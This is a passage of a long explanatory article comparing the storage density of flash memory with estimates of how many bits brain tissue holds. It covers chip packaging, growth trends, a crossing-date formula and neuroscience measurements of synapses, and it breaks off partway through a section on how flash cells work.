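# Storage density in electronics compared with the brain: trends, crossing dates and forecasts

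## What storage density is and how a crossing date is calculated

Storage density is the amount of data that a medium holds in a given space. Engineers use it to compare disks, tapes and chips. Brains also store information in a limited space, so the same measure can be used to compare them with electronics. A storage medium's crossing date is the year, past or future, when a brain-sized volume of it can first hold as much data as a stated estimate of the brain's capacity.

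A human brain has a volume of about 1.25 litres. KIOXIA (2025), a Japanese manufacturer of flash memory, announced a drive that stores 245.76 terabytes in the 2.5-inch format, which measures about 100 by 70 by 15 millimetres. Flash memory chips store data as electric charge in microscopic cells and keep it without power. Twelve of these drives take up about as much room as a brain and hold about 2.9 petabytes, or 2.9 million gigabytes. The brain's capacity is much less certain. The main estimate, the synaptic figure, is about 1 to 1.5 billion bits per cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If the whole brain had that density, it would hold about 160 to 230 terabytes, less than one of these drives.

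### Bits, synapses and two kinds of density

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as 0 and 1. Anything with *n* distinguishable states can store log₂ *n* bits, so a flash cell that can hold any of 16 levels of charge stores four bits. Eight bits make a byte. Manufacturers generally give the capacity of bare memory chips in bits and that of finished products in bytes, as EE Times' *Leading the AI Evolution with Innovative 2mm Flash Memory Assembly Technology* (2025) explains. Tb stands for terabit and TB for terabyte. KIOXIA's largest flash component contains 32 chips of 2 Tb each, for a total of 64 Tb, or 8 TB.

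The brain's nearest counterpart to a memory cell is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell, or neuron, signals another. At most synapses, an electrical pulse makes the sending neuron release a chemical into a gap about 20 nanometres wide, and receptors on the receiving neuron turn the chemical signal back into an electrical one. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron. Activity can change a synapse's strength for a long time, and most neuroscientists think that the pattern of strengths stores much of what a person remembers. As with the flash cell, the number of bits a synapse can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different strengths it can reliably take.

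Areal density is the number of bits stored per unit of surface area, given here in gigabits per square millimetre. The industry usually uses square inches (1 square inch is 645 square millimetres). In *Data Storage Trends*, a survey from IBM's tape storage group, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) put the best flash chips of 2025 at about 18,600 gigabits per square inch (29 per square millimetre) and the best hard disks at about 2,130 (3.3 per square millimetre).

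A comparison with the brain requires volumetric density, the number of bits per unit of volume, given here in bits per cubic millimetre. It equals areal density divided by thickness, so the two rise in proportion if thickness stays the same. TechInsights (2017), a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, found an areal density of 4.40 gigabits per square millimetre in a flash chip from Intel and Micron with 64 layers of cells. Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron B47R 3D CTF CuA NAND Die, World’s First 176L (195T)* gives 10.27 gigabits per square millimetre for a later Micron chip with 176 layers. AnandTech's *Micron Announces 176-layer 3D NAND* reports that the newer chip is 45 micrometres thick, about the same as Micron's 64-layer chips. Areal and volumetric density therefore both grew about 2.3-fold.

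### From the cell array to the finished drive

The smallest volume one can count is the cell array, the block of stacked cells. In Micron's 176-layer chip, the array is just over 11 micrometres tall. Dividing the chip's 10.27 gigabits per square millimetre by that height gives about 930 billion bits per cubic millimetre.

An array needs other circuits to select its cells, sense their charge and pass the data out. The whole piece of silicon, including these circuits, is called the die. Micron puts much of this circuitry underneath the array, but the array still does not cover the whole die. In the Intel and Micron chips that TechInsights measured, it covered 84.9% of a 32-layer die and 89.8% of the 64-layer one. Thickness reduces density far more than this uncovered area does. Factories build the layers on a silicon wafer thick enough to survive handling, then grind away most of its back.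 EE Times reported that KIOXIA grinds its wafers from 0.8 millimetres down to 30–40 micrometres, which shrinks the volume at least twentyfold without changing the number of bits. Even so, about three-quarters of the height of Micron's 45-micrometre die stores nothing, and the density of the whole die is about 230 billion bits per cubic millimetre.

A bare die is fragile and has no connections to the outside, so manufacturers stack several in a package. TechInsights' *KIOXIA FXZ5_512G 162L 512 Gb TLC 3D NAND Transistor Characterization* describes a package of 13.5 by 11.5 by 0.9 millimetres with eight dies of 512 gigabits, in two stacks of four. These dies have nearly the same areal density as Micron's, but the package holds only about 29 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The two stacks cover about 65% of the footprint, and each is only four dies high in a package that also contains a wiring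 board, solder balls and resin. If KIOXIA's dies were as thick as Micron's, silicon would fill about an eighth of the package.

Taller stacks spread that overhead over more dies. KIOXIA's 32-die package measures 11.5 by 13.5 millimetres and is less than 2 millimetres high, so it stores at least 206 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The dies take up 1 to 1.3 millimetres of the height. Adhesive film separates them, each die is offset slightly from the one below so that a wire can reach its edge, and 100 micrometres of resin must cover the top. According to EE Times, an extra 2 micrometres per die would add 64 micrometres to the stack and leave dies and wires sticking out of the resin.

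Besides packaged memory, a drive contains a controller chip, circuit boards, connectors, a case and a lot of empty space. KIOXIA's 245.76-terabyte drive uses 32-die stacks and needs at least 31 packages of 8 terabytes each. Those 31 packages occupy about 9,600 of the drive's roughly 105,000 cubic millimetres, which is less than a tenth of its volume.

| Level | Product | Bits per cubic millimetre |
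|---|---|---|
| Cell array | Micron, 176 layers | about 930 billion |
| Die | Micron, 176 layers | about 230 billion |
| Package | KIOXIA, 8 dies of 162 layers | about 29 billion |
| Package | KIOXIA, 32 dies (2025) | about 206 billion |
| Drive | KIOXIA, 245.76 TB (2025) | about 19 billion |

Density could also be calculated for larger volumes, up to whole rooms of equipment. David Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) describes a proposal by the storage engineer Ethan Miller for an archive of flash modules holding 500 petabytes per rack. If the rack is 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 deep and 2 tall, its density is about 2.8 billion bits per cubic millimetre, including the air inside it.

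The fairest level to compare with the brain is a matter of judgement. The synaptic figure counts the whole volume of cortex, including blood vessels, cell bodies and wiring as well as synapses, so comparing it with a bare cell array would overstate silicon's relative density. The package is a closer match because its volume also includes wiring and supporting material. The drive is a stricter test because its volume includes the housing too.

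### Moore's law and three separate trends

People often explain growth in storage density by Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's original paper, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), described a yearly doubling in the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but beyond some point too many chips come out defective. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

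Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for a factor of about 32, and better circuit and device design, which wasted less of the surface, for the remaining factor of about 100. The part of Moore's law that came from larger chips did not raise density, which grew about 3,200-fold in 16 years, or 66% a year, while the component count grew by 100% a year. Moore thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

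Areal density that doubles every two years grows 41% a year. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, treats this as the ideal case for storage. If a given area of the medium always costs the same, the cost of a bit then falls 29% a year. The density of real media has grown more slowly. Lauhoff and Shahidi put growth from 2012 to 2025 at 31% a year for flash, 19% for tape and 8.5% for hard disks.

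Those rates are for bits per area, and bits per volume can grow at a different rate. KIOXIA went from 16 to 32 dies per package in a year using the same 2-terabit die, so the package's capacity doubled while the areal density of the silicon did not change. Similarly, a hard disk stores more bits per volume if its maker fits another platter into the same case.

A third measure, bits per dollar, can grow faster or slower than areal density. The areal density of flash grew 31% a year, which would have cut the cost of a bit by about 24% a year if the price per square millimetre had stayed constant. Lauhoff and Shahidi report a fall of only 17%, so flash became roughly 9% more expensive per unit of area each year. For hard disks, by contrast, the cost of a bit fell 13% a year although areal density rose only 8.5%. These comparisons are rough because the costs are average prices over everything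 sold, while the densities are those of the best product on the market.

Over shorter periods, price and density can follow different trends. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for flash would rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026. In *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, Han (2026) reports that by early November, after about 18 months of increases, suppliers were saying that prices could go no higher. A dollar bought fewer bits during those months, though no chip had become less dense. Some products may have become less dense, however. Evertiq reports that PC makers were fitting smaller-capacity drives to mainstream models to save money, and a drive with half the memory in the same case has half the volumetric density. A crossing date should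 therefore be calculated from the densest product on sale, and a price trend cannot be used in place of a density trend.

### The crossing formula

Suppose a medium's density grows by the same percentage every year. After *t* years it equals the present density multiplied by (1 + annual growth rate) to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the target and taking logarithms gives the time to the crossing:

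**years = ln(target density / present density) / ln(1 + annual growth rate)**

The same calculation works with doubling times, which are easier to handle mentally:

**years = log₂(target density / present density) × doubling time**

where the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate).

A medium with a tenth of the target density must double its density 3.32 times to reach the target. If density grows 10% a year, it doubles every 7.3 years and reaches the target in about 24 years. At 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and reaches the target in about 9 years. If the medium is already denser than the target, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the crossing happened that many years ago, provided that density grew at the same rate in the past.

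Both densities must be per unit volume, and the growth rate must describe the same level of silicon as the starting density. Area and volume are easy to mix up because most published growth rates are for area. If areal density grows 30% a year while the chip becomes 5% thicker each year, volumetric density grows by about 24% a year, and closing a tenfold gap takes nearly 11 years.

The faster a medium's storage density grows, the less an error in the estimate of the brain's density shifts the crossing date. A tenfold error moves the date by 9 years at 30% annual growth and by 24 years at 10%, whatever the size of the original gap. For slow-growing media, the growth rate is also a large source of error. Rosenthal estimates from a chart by Lauhoff and Shahidi that hard disk density has grown about 11% a year since around 2010, while Lauhoff and Shahidi's own summary gives 8.5% for 2012 to 2025.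 A tenfold gap closes in 22 years at 11% and in 28 years at 8.5%.

The weakest assumption is that growth stays constant. Rosenthal attributes the steady rise of flash to stacking cells vertically and storing several bits in each, and expects the industry to reach the limits of both. Moore used a better method of extrapolation in his 1975 paper. He split growth into its causes and asked how long each could last. Larger chips and finer lines together had contributed about 50% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, so the annual doubling had to end once improvements in design ran out. A forecaster in 1975 who relied on annual doubling would have predicted a thousandfold increase by 1985, while a doubling every two years gives a date of 1995.

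## How many bits a cubic millimetre of brain holds

The storage density of brain tissue is the number of synapses in a cubic millimetre multiplied by the number of bits each one holds. Anatomists can count synapses in electron microscope images. The number of bits is harder to measure. No instrument can read the strengths of hundreds of neighbouring synapses the way a flash chip reads the charge in its cells, so researchers measure the size of synapses instead.

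Most synapses that excite the receiving neuron sit on dendritic spines, which stick out from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Each spine has a tiny bulb, called the head, on a thin neck. The signal arrives along an axon, the sending neuron's output fibre. A spine with a larger head has more receptors, and the axon facing it keeps more packets of transmitter ready for release, so head volume is a good proxy for the strength of the synapse. The number of bits follows from how many head volumes one can reliably tell apart.

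### Twenty-six sizes in a rat's hippocampus

The best-known measurement comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images of area CA1 of the hippocampus from three adult rats. The hippocampus helps form new memories of facts and events. In one rat they reconstructed everything inside a block of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and found 449 synapses.

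To separate meaningful differences in size from noise, Bartol and colleagues needed synapses that ought to be identical. An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both receive the same pulses and the same neuron responds to them. If size records the history of activity, the two spines should end up equally large, and any remaining difference is the imprecision of the process. They found 10 such pairs in the block and 7 more in the other two rats.

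The paired spines matched closely in volume, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean) of 0.083. Small spines matched as well as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites had a coefficient of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs. Seventeen pairs drawn at random from the block would match as closely as the real pairs about once in 5,000 attempts.

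Head volumes varied 60-fold from the smallest to the largest. Bartol and colleagues asked how many distinct sizes fit into that range if each is blurred by 8.3% and an ideal observer must assign a spine to the right side of a boundary 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Under those conditions, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

**number of sizes = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26**

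The factor 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold, which gives 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the number of bits.

The block has a volume of 180 cubic micrometres, so it contains about 2.5 synapses per cubic micrometre, or 2.5 billion per cubic millimetre. At 4.7 bits each, they hold about 12 billion bits per cubic millimetre, which is the upper synaptic figure.

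This estimate is probably a little high even for this piece of tissue. The block is so small that its edges cut through 142 of the 449 synapses, so how one counts those affects the result. The standard correction counts synapses that cross three of the block's six faces and ignores those that cross the other three. That would remove roughly half of the 142 and lower the result to about 10 billion bits.

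### The same spines measured again

Three of the 2015 authors later studied the same block again with a different method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier calculation lays its sizes end to end across the whole range of spine volumes, including parts where no spine falls, so one unusually large spine can greatly change the number of sizes. When they added a spine of 0.55 cubic micrometres, known from an older study of the same brain area, the old method gave 39 sizes.

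Their own method sorts all 288 spine heads in the block by volume. The first bin starts at the smallest head and includes every head that differs from it by no more than paired spines typically differ from each other. The next head starts a new bin, and so on up to the largest. They measured a median coefficient of variation of 0.12 for the 10 pairs in the block, noticeably worse than 0.083, so each bin spans an increase of about 19% in volume. But they also used the block's full 163-fold range of sizes, which has room for about 30 bins of that width. They found 24 because parts of the range contained no spines, and including the extra-large spine raised the count only to 25.

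If all 24 sizes were equally common, a spine's size would carry 4.59 bits. It actually carries 4.1 bits, because some sizes are more common than others, which makes a spine's size partly predictable. This figure is the Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which size a spine has. The number of sizes has a standard error of 5.4, but the number of bits depends on its logarithm, so the error in bits is only about 0.4. The 2015 result therefore held up in this tissue, though the estimate is about half a bit lower.

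The number of bits per synapse varies with the tissue and its recent activity. In *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) found only 5 sizes and 2 bits in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Strong stimulation can strengthen synapses for hours or longer, an effect called long-term potentiation. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, the same group reports that such stimulation raised the figure from 2 bits to 3 after half an hour, and that it was 2.7 after two hours. Using the older method, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) had obtained 2.7 bits before stimulation and 3.7 after it, in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*. The 4.7 bits often quoted for a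 synapse is thus the highest of several values from one small structure in one species.

### An estimate for the cortex

In a much broader study, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) collected published measurements of spines from mice, rats, monkeys, humans and several other mammals, and calculated the entropy of the spread of sizes in each set. This did not require paired spines, but they needed another way to decide how small a difference in size counts.

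The reason is that a quantity that varies continuously has no finite entropy until one fixes a resolution. Their formula is approximately

**H ≈ h − log₂ Δx**

where *h* describes how widely the sizes spread and Δx is the smallest meaningful difference. They derived Δx from a model of actin, the protein whose filaments give a spine its shape, by assuming that the number of actin molecules across a spine fluctuates at random. To find *h*, they fitted standard mathematical curves to several thousand human spines. The curves fitted well enough that a mean and a standard deviation were sufficient for the many studies that had not published every spine.

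Karbowski and Urban estimated that the volume or surface area of a spine holds 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or roughly 4 to 10 distinguishable states. They then assumed that cortex has half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, and that this density is about the same in large and small brains. This gives a synaptic figure of 1 to 1.5 billion bits per cubic millimetre, or 1 to 1.5 trillion per cubic centimetre.

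The weakest part of this estimate is the resolution, Δx. Halving it adds one bit per spine, and therefore half a billion bits per cubic millimetre. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, Karbowski and Urban get 2.7 to 2.8 bits per spine, while methods based on paired spines give 4.1 to 4.7 in area CA1. The advantage of paired spines is that their precision is measured rather than modelled. If cortical spines were as precise as those in CA1, which nobody has established, the cortex would hold 2 to 2.4 billion bits per cubic millimetre.

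### Synapse counts in human tissue

The assumed half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre can be checked against counts in human brains. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025) examined autopsy tissue from three people. They found an average of 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, with layers ranging from 350 to 470 million. In *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field*, Montero-Crespo, Dominguez-Alvaro and colleagues (2020) found an average of 670 million per cubic millimetre in the CA1 field of the hippocampus, with a range of 450 to 990 million.

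*Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* (Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe, 2026) reports synapse densities in temporal cortex that surgeons removed from living patients to treat epilepsy. Five samples that looked normal had 0.58 to 0.77 synapses per cubic micrometre. Three samples from patients with corpora amylacea, small deposits that accompany ageing and disease, had 0.33 to 0.41 and had also lost neurons.

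These counts are all for neuropil, the mesh of fibres and synapses between the cell bodies and the blood vessels. Neuropil makes up 86–96% of the entorhinal cortex, depending on the layer, and at least 90% of CA1. If the share in the temporal cortex is similar, the healthy samples contain very roughly 0.37 to 0.7 billion synapses per cubic millimetre of whole tissue, and half a billion is a reasonable middle value. At 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, the full range gives 0.7 to 2.4 billion bits per cubic millimetre, which is somewhat wider than Karbowski and Urban's range.

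The human counts also explain most of the gap between the synaptic figure and the upper one. Bartol and colleagues took their block from the stratum radiatum, a layer of the hippocampus, where the rat tissue had about 2.5 synapses per cubic micrometre. Montero-Crespo and colleagues measured 0.67 in the same layer in humans. Even at 4.1 bits per synapse, the human layer would hold only about 2.6 billion bits per cubic millimetre. The upper synaptic figure is best read as what a very dense piece of mammalian brain might hold, and is a poor estimate for a typical piece of human brain.

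Another advantage of starting from the volume is that it doesn't require the total number of synapses in the brain, for which published figures vary widely. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a study of how much data a map of all human synapses would take up, Nowinski (2024) lists counts of 30 to 138 billion neurons and uses 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron.

Most popular estimates of the brain's capacity start from such totals. *Information storage in the brain*, last updated in 2020 by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives 10 to 100 terabytes. The range comes from the journalist Forrest Wickman, who reported in 2012 that most computational neuroscientists believed it. The calculation behind it assigns one byte to each of 100 trillion synapses. To store a byte, a synapse would need 256 distinguishable strengths, about ten times as many as Bartol and colleagues found.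 AI Impacts' own count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes at one byte each, but the group kept the lower range because it was the common view.

At 2 to 3 bits per synapse, the range used for the synaptic figure, AI Impacts' synapse count gives 45 to 120 terabytes. That is less than the 160 to 230 terabytes for a whole brain with the density of cortex, because a real brain is not all cortex. Much of it is white matter, bundles of long axons with few synapses. The cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, has spines so uniform in size that Karbowski and Urban found only 35–45% of the maximum possible entropy in them. Spread over the whole brain, 45 to 120 terabytes is about 0.3 to 0.8 billion bits per cubic millimetre. Using this average instead of the cortical value would lower the target by a factor of no more than about five.

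### Why a distinguishable size is not a stored bit

In a flash drive, the controller chooses a level of charge for a cell, writes it, and later reads the same level back. The measurements of spines show only that many sizes exist and that some process sets them precisely. For several reasons, a distinguishable size may not provide a bit that the brain can use.

Entropy measures variety, whatever its cause, so a set of completely random sizes would have high entropy but store nothing about the animal's past. Karbowski and Urban found more entropy in the length of spines, 4 to 5 bits, than in their volume. Yet Bartol and colleagues found that the necks of paired spines differed in length even though the heads matched, and that neck length was unrelated to head size. Length apparently varies for reasons other than the two synapses' shared history.

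Synapses may also store overlapping information. In the extreme case of the paired spines, each carries 4.7 bits by the calculation above, but because they are the same size, the pair holds about 4.7 bits in total, not 9.4. Such pairs are rare in the block, but weaker dependence among many synapses would also reduce the total and is harder to detect.

Then there is the problem of reading the value. An arriving pulse often releases no transmitter at all. If it does so with probability *p*, the number of pulses needed to average out this randomness to a given coefficient of variation is

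**n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)**

Bartol and colleagues used the formula to estimate how long a synapse must average its input before its size can become this precise. For a coefficient of 0.083, they calculated 145 pulses at a release probability of one half and 1,306 at one tenth, which would take 2.4 and 22 minutes at one pulse per second. The same statistics apply to the receiving neuron, because one pulse is not enough to determine which of 26 strengths a synapse has. People recognise a face in well under a second, which is far shorter than these averaging times.

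The precision can still be useful, because a neuron adds up signals from thousands of synapses, and errors in single synapses partly cancel in the sum. But we have to look at a whole network to find out how useful the stored values are. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* uses a suitable measure, the information that the retrieved patterns share with the original ones, divided by the number of synapses. Recall errors and redundancy both lower this number.

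The theory is less complete for the connections themselves. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) offers what it describes as the first framework for calculating how much information the strengths of single synapses, pairs and larger groups carry about the data a network has stored. The framework covers densely connected model networks that learn by a simple rule. Nobody has yet made the corresponding measurement in brain tissue, which would require knowing both what the animal had learned and the size of every spine.

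### What model networks can retrieve

In models of memory, retrieval generally yields less than one bit per synapse. Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* works through an example by the physicist John Hopfield. A thousand model neurons represent facts about people, and given a few facts about a person, the network fills in the rest. A full description of one person covers 50 properties, such as a name, with 20 possible values each, so it contains 50 × log₂ 20, or 216 bits. Each neuron connects to all the others through synapses that are either on or off, which gives nearly a million bits of raw storage.

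A million bits would be enough to describe about 4,500 people, but in Hopfield's simulations recall became noticeably worse at about 250. Each synapse was then yielding only 0.05 bits, because memories share synapses and each new memory interferes a little with the old ones. Collins and Jin compare this with a design that gives every memory its own neuron, connected to the neurons for that person's properties. This design stores twice as many people with the same number of synapses, but still retrieves only 0.11 bits per synapse.

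The theoretical limits are somewhat higher. In the model named after David Willshaw, the network learns a pattern by switching on every synapse between neurons that are active together. Each new pattern switches on more synapses, until a partial cue starts to activate the wrong neurons. At best, a very large network of this kind can retrieve ln 2, or 0.69, bits per synapse. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) note in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* that the limit for plausible models with graded synaptic strengths stays below one bit per synapse, even if the strengths are infinitely precise.

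*The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* reports that the number of memories a model of the hippocampus can retrieve grows in proportion to the number of modifiable synapses on each neuron. The model can also hold more memories if each one activates fewer neurons, but each memory then contains less information, so the number of bits rises much more slowly than the number of memories.

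At half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, the Willshaw limit works out to about 350 million bits, and Hopfield's network would store about 27 million. Real neurons may use better methods than these models. But the models have a fixed task and perfectly reliable parts, so it would be surprising if a noisy brain retrieved all 2 to 3 bits that a spine's size could represent.

### What people can be shown to remember

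Estimates based on memory tests rather than brain tissue are much lower. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took a memory test. He measured in bits how much better they did than people who had not seen the material, then divided by the study time, which gave rates of roughly one or two bits per second. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years, so learning at one bit per second would add up to about 1.5 billion bits. Landauer also allowed for forgetting and tried other approaches, such as estimating the knowledge that adults need for what they do. His estimates clustered around a billion bits.

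1.5 billion bits is less than 200 megabytes. Dividing this by the brain's volume of 1.25 million cubic millimetres gives the behavioural figure of about 1,000 bits per cubic millimetre, one-millionth of the synaptic figure.

Part of the gap arises because the two numbers measure different things. Landauer estimated how much people have in memory, while the size of a spine bears on how much could fit. His tests also reveal little about motor skills, or about the knowledge a brain needs to interpret what the eyes deliver. And they count compressed information. If a subject has to tell an old picture from a new one, the score reflects only the few details needed for that choice. Collins and Jin similarly note of their own calculation that a physical memory has to be substantially larger than the most compact description of its contents.

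These considerations could account for a factor of a hundred, perhaps a thousand. Inefficient retrieval accounts for some more, but even Hopfield's network, at 27 million bits per cubic millimetre, is 27,000 times above the behavioural figure. Landauer speculated that a great surplus of hardware allows people to retrieve facts so flexibly. If he was right, comparing a brain with a flash drive by raw capacity counts space that the brain uses for something other than storing more facts. The behavioural figure is useful as a lower bound, because any storage medium that replaced human memory would need at least that much.

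### Wiring as a second store

The brain may also hold more than the synaptic figure, because synapses appear and disappear in adult brains, and the choice of which neurons to connect can store information just as the choice of strength can. Knoblauch and colleagues put the maximum per synapse at the logarithm of the number of possible strengths plus the logarithm of the number of possible targets. A synapse that could connect to any of 1,000 neurons would gain up to 10 bits from its location, compared with the 2 to 5 bits in its size.

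A small network of 49 possible synapses illustrates the effect. After the network has learned its patterns, 21 synapses are still silent. Removing them leaves recall unchanged, and the remaining 28 each hold 1.75 times as much information. An adult brain could do something similar continuously by dropping unused synapses and growing new ones elsewhere. In the models of Knoblauch and colleagues, this raises the retrievable information above the one-bit limit that applies to fixed wiring.

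A synapse can form only where an axon passes within a spine's reach of a dendrite. If a quarter of these places have a synapse, recording which ones do takes 0.81 bits per place, or 3.2 bits per synapse. That is a useful addition, but far less than the 10 or more bits that a free choice among neurons would give. Collins and Jin, drawing on earlier work, estimate that wiring and strength together hold 5 to 10 bits per synapse, or 2.5 to 5 billion bits per cubic millimetre of cortex. They then divide by ten to allow for redundancy, which gives about one bit per synapse. A credible estimate that includes wiring can therefore be lower than the synaptic figure, which leaves it out.

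Stepanyants and Escobar (2011), in *Statistical traces of long-term memories stored in strengths and patterns*, give some indirect support to the idea that connection strengths and connection patterns both matter for memory. They analysed 166 sets of spine measurements from mice, rats, monkeys and humans, and concluded that the number of spines in different cortical areas is close to the best for storing memories in strengths and patterns combined. However, a spine count that suits storage doesn't prove that the brain stores that much. Genes and early development also determine much of the wiring, and that part holds no information about the individual's experiences.

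### Memory inside the cell

A more radical proposal is that synapses are not the brain's main memory store. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam Philip King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that animals remember quantities, such as the delay between a signal and food or the distance back to a nest, and calculate with them. A synapse's strength combines the effects of many past events, and Gallistel doubts that any mechanism could recover one particular delay from it. A molecule that works like a written number would be better suited to storing quantities, and biology already has some. Each unit in a strand of DNA or RNA is one of four kinds, so it can store two bits, and maintaining a strand takes little energy.

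Two experiments have encouraged this view. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, trained single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating their input fibres. The neurons learned to pause their firing after a particular delay, although the input had no pattern that could have marked the time, which suggests that the cell itself stored the interval. Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia*, gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made their defensive reflex last longer. Injecting RNA from these slugs into untrained ones made their reflex last longer too.

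With 86 billion neurons in 1.25 litres, the brain has on average about 69,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. If each neuron stored information in a strand of RNA, the strand would need to be only 7,000 to 11,000 units long to match the synaptic figure for storage density. A million bits per neuron would give about fifty times the synaptic figure.

But neither experiment shows storage on that scale. A neuron that can set a delay to one of 32 values stores 5 bits that way, which adds a negligible 350,000 bits or so per cubic millimetre. The RNA from the sea slugs transferred a general increase in sensitivity. A chemical signal that switches genes on or off could produce that increase without encoding any particular event. No one has found machinery that writes an experience into a DNA or RNA sequence, or that reads one back as fast as thought requires.

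There is also direct evidence that synapses store memories. Nabavi and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, taught rats to fear stimulation of a nerve pathway. Weakening the pathway's synapses removed the fear response, and strengthening them again restored it. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, used light to shrink spines that had grown while mice practised balancing on a rotating rod, and the mice lost the skill. A defender of molecular memory can answer that the synapses only give access to a store somewhere else. That is possible, but there would then be no evidence of the store's size.

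Molecules take part in memory at synapses. *A New Principle for Information Storage in an Enzymatic Pathway Model* describes a cycle of enzymes in which calcium concentration sets the fraction of molecules that carry a phosphate group. That fraction can take a range of values, and random fluctuations blur it less when more molecules are present. But if such a cycle maintains the strength of a synapse, its bits are the same ones already inferred from the size of the spine, so adding them would count them twice.

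The synaptic figure is the most defensible of the three for comparisons with electronics. It refers to cortex and fits the counts in human tissue, although it measures possible storage rather than proven memories. The table converts the other estimates to the same unit, using half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre where the source gives bits per synapse. It omits molecular memory because no measurement exists.

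| Estimate | Basis | Bits per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural figure | Landauer's 1.5 billion bits, spread over the whole brain | about 1,000 |
| Retrieval in Hopfield's network | 0.05 bits per synapse | about 27 million |
| AI Impacts | 10 to 100 terabytes, spread over the whole brain | 64 to 640 million |
| Retrieval limit of Willshaw's model | 0.69 bits per synapse | about 350 million |
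| **Synaptic figure** | Karbowski and Urban, spine sizes in cortex | 1 to 1.5 billion |
| Strength and wiring, before redundancy | Collins and Jin, 5 to 10 bits per synapse | 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Upper synaptic figure | Bartol and colleagues, dense rat hippocampus | about 12 billion |

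## Flash memory chips: how stacking layers raises density

Since about 2013, flash chips have become denser mainly because manufacturers stack more layers of cells on the same piece of silicon. Stacking raises bits per unit of area much faster than bits per unit of volume, so the advertised densities of new chips overstate how quickly flash's density lead over the brain is growing.

### How a flash cell stores bits

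A flash cell is a transistor, a switch in which the voltage on a terminal called the gate controls whether current can flow through a piece of silicon called the channel. A layer between the gate and the channel, insulated on both sides, can hold electrons. To write to the cell, the chip applies a high voltage to the gate, which pulls electrons through the insulation into this layer. Their negative charge counteracts the gate voltage, which raises the cell's threshold voltage, the lowest gate voltage that switches the transistor on. As imec, a Belgian chip research centre, explains, the threshold voltage encodes the data, and the chip reads it by measuring the current through the channel.

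With one bit per cell, the chip can read a cell by applying a single test voltage and checking whether current flows. *PDA-LSTM* (2025), a paper on arranging data in flash memory, describes how a chip stores *n* bits per cell by dividing the range of threshold voltages into 2ⁿ intervals. The range stays about the same, so each extra bit halves the width of an interval and leaves less room for error.

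### From flat cells to stacked ones

For more than twenty years, manufacturers laid flash cells side by side on the silicon and raised density by making them smaller. Cell size is usually measured by the half pitch, which is half the distance from one line of cells to the next. A flat cell covers at least a square two half pitches wide. According to imec, shrinking stopped at a half pitch of about 15 nanometres because cells became unreliable and disturbed each other electrically. A cell that small holds so few electrons that losing a few noticeably changes its level, and the charge in neighbouring cells also shifts its threshold voltage.

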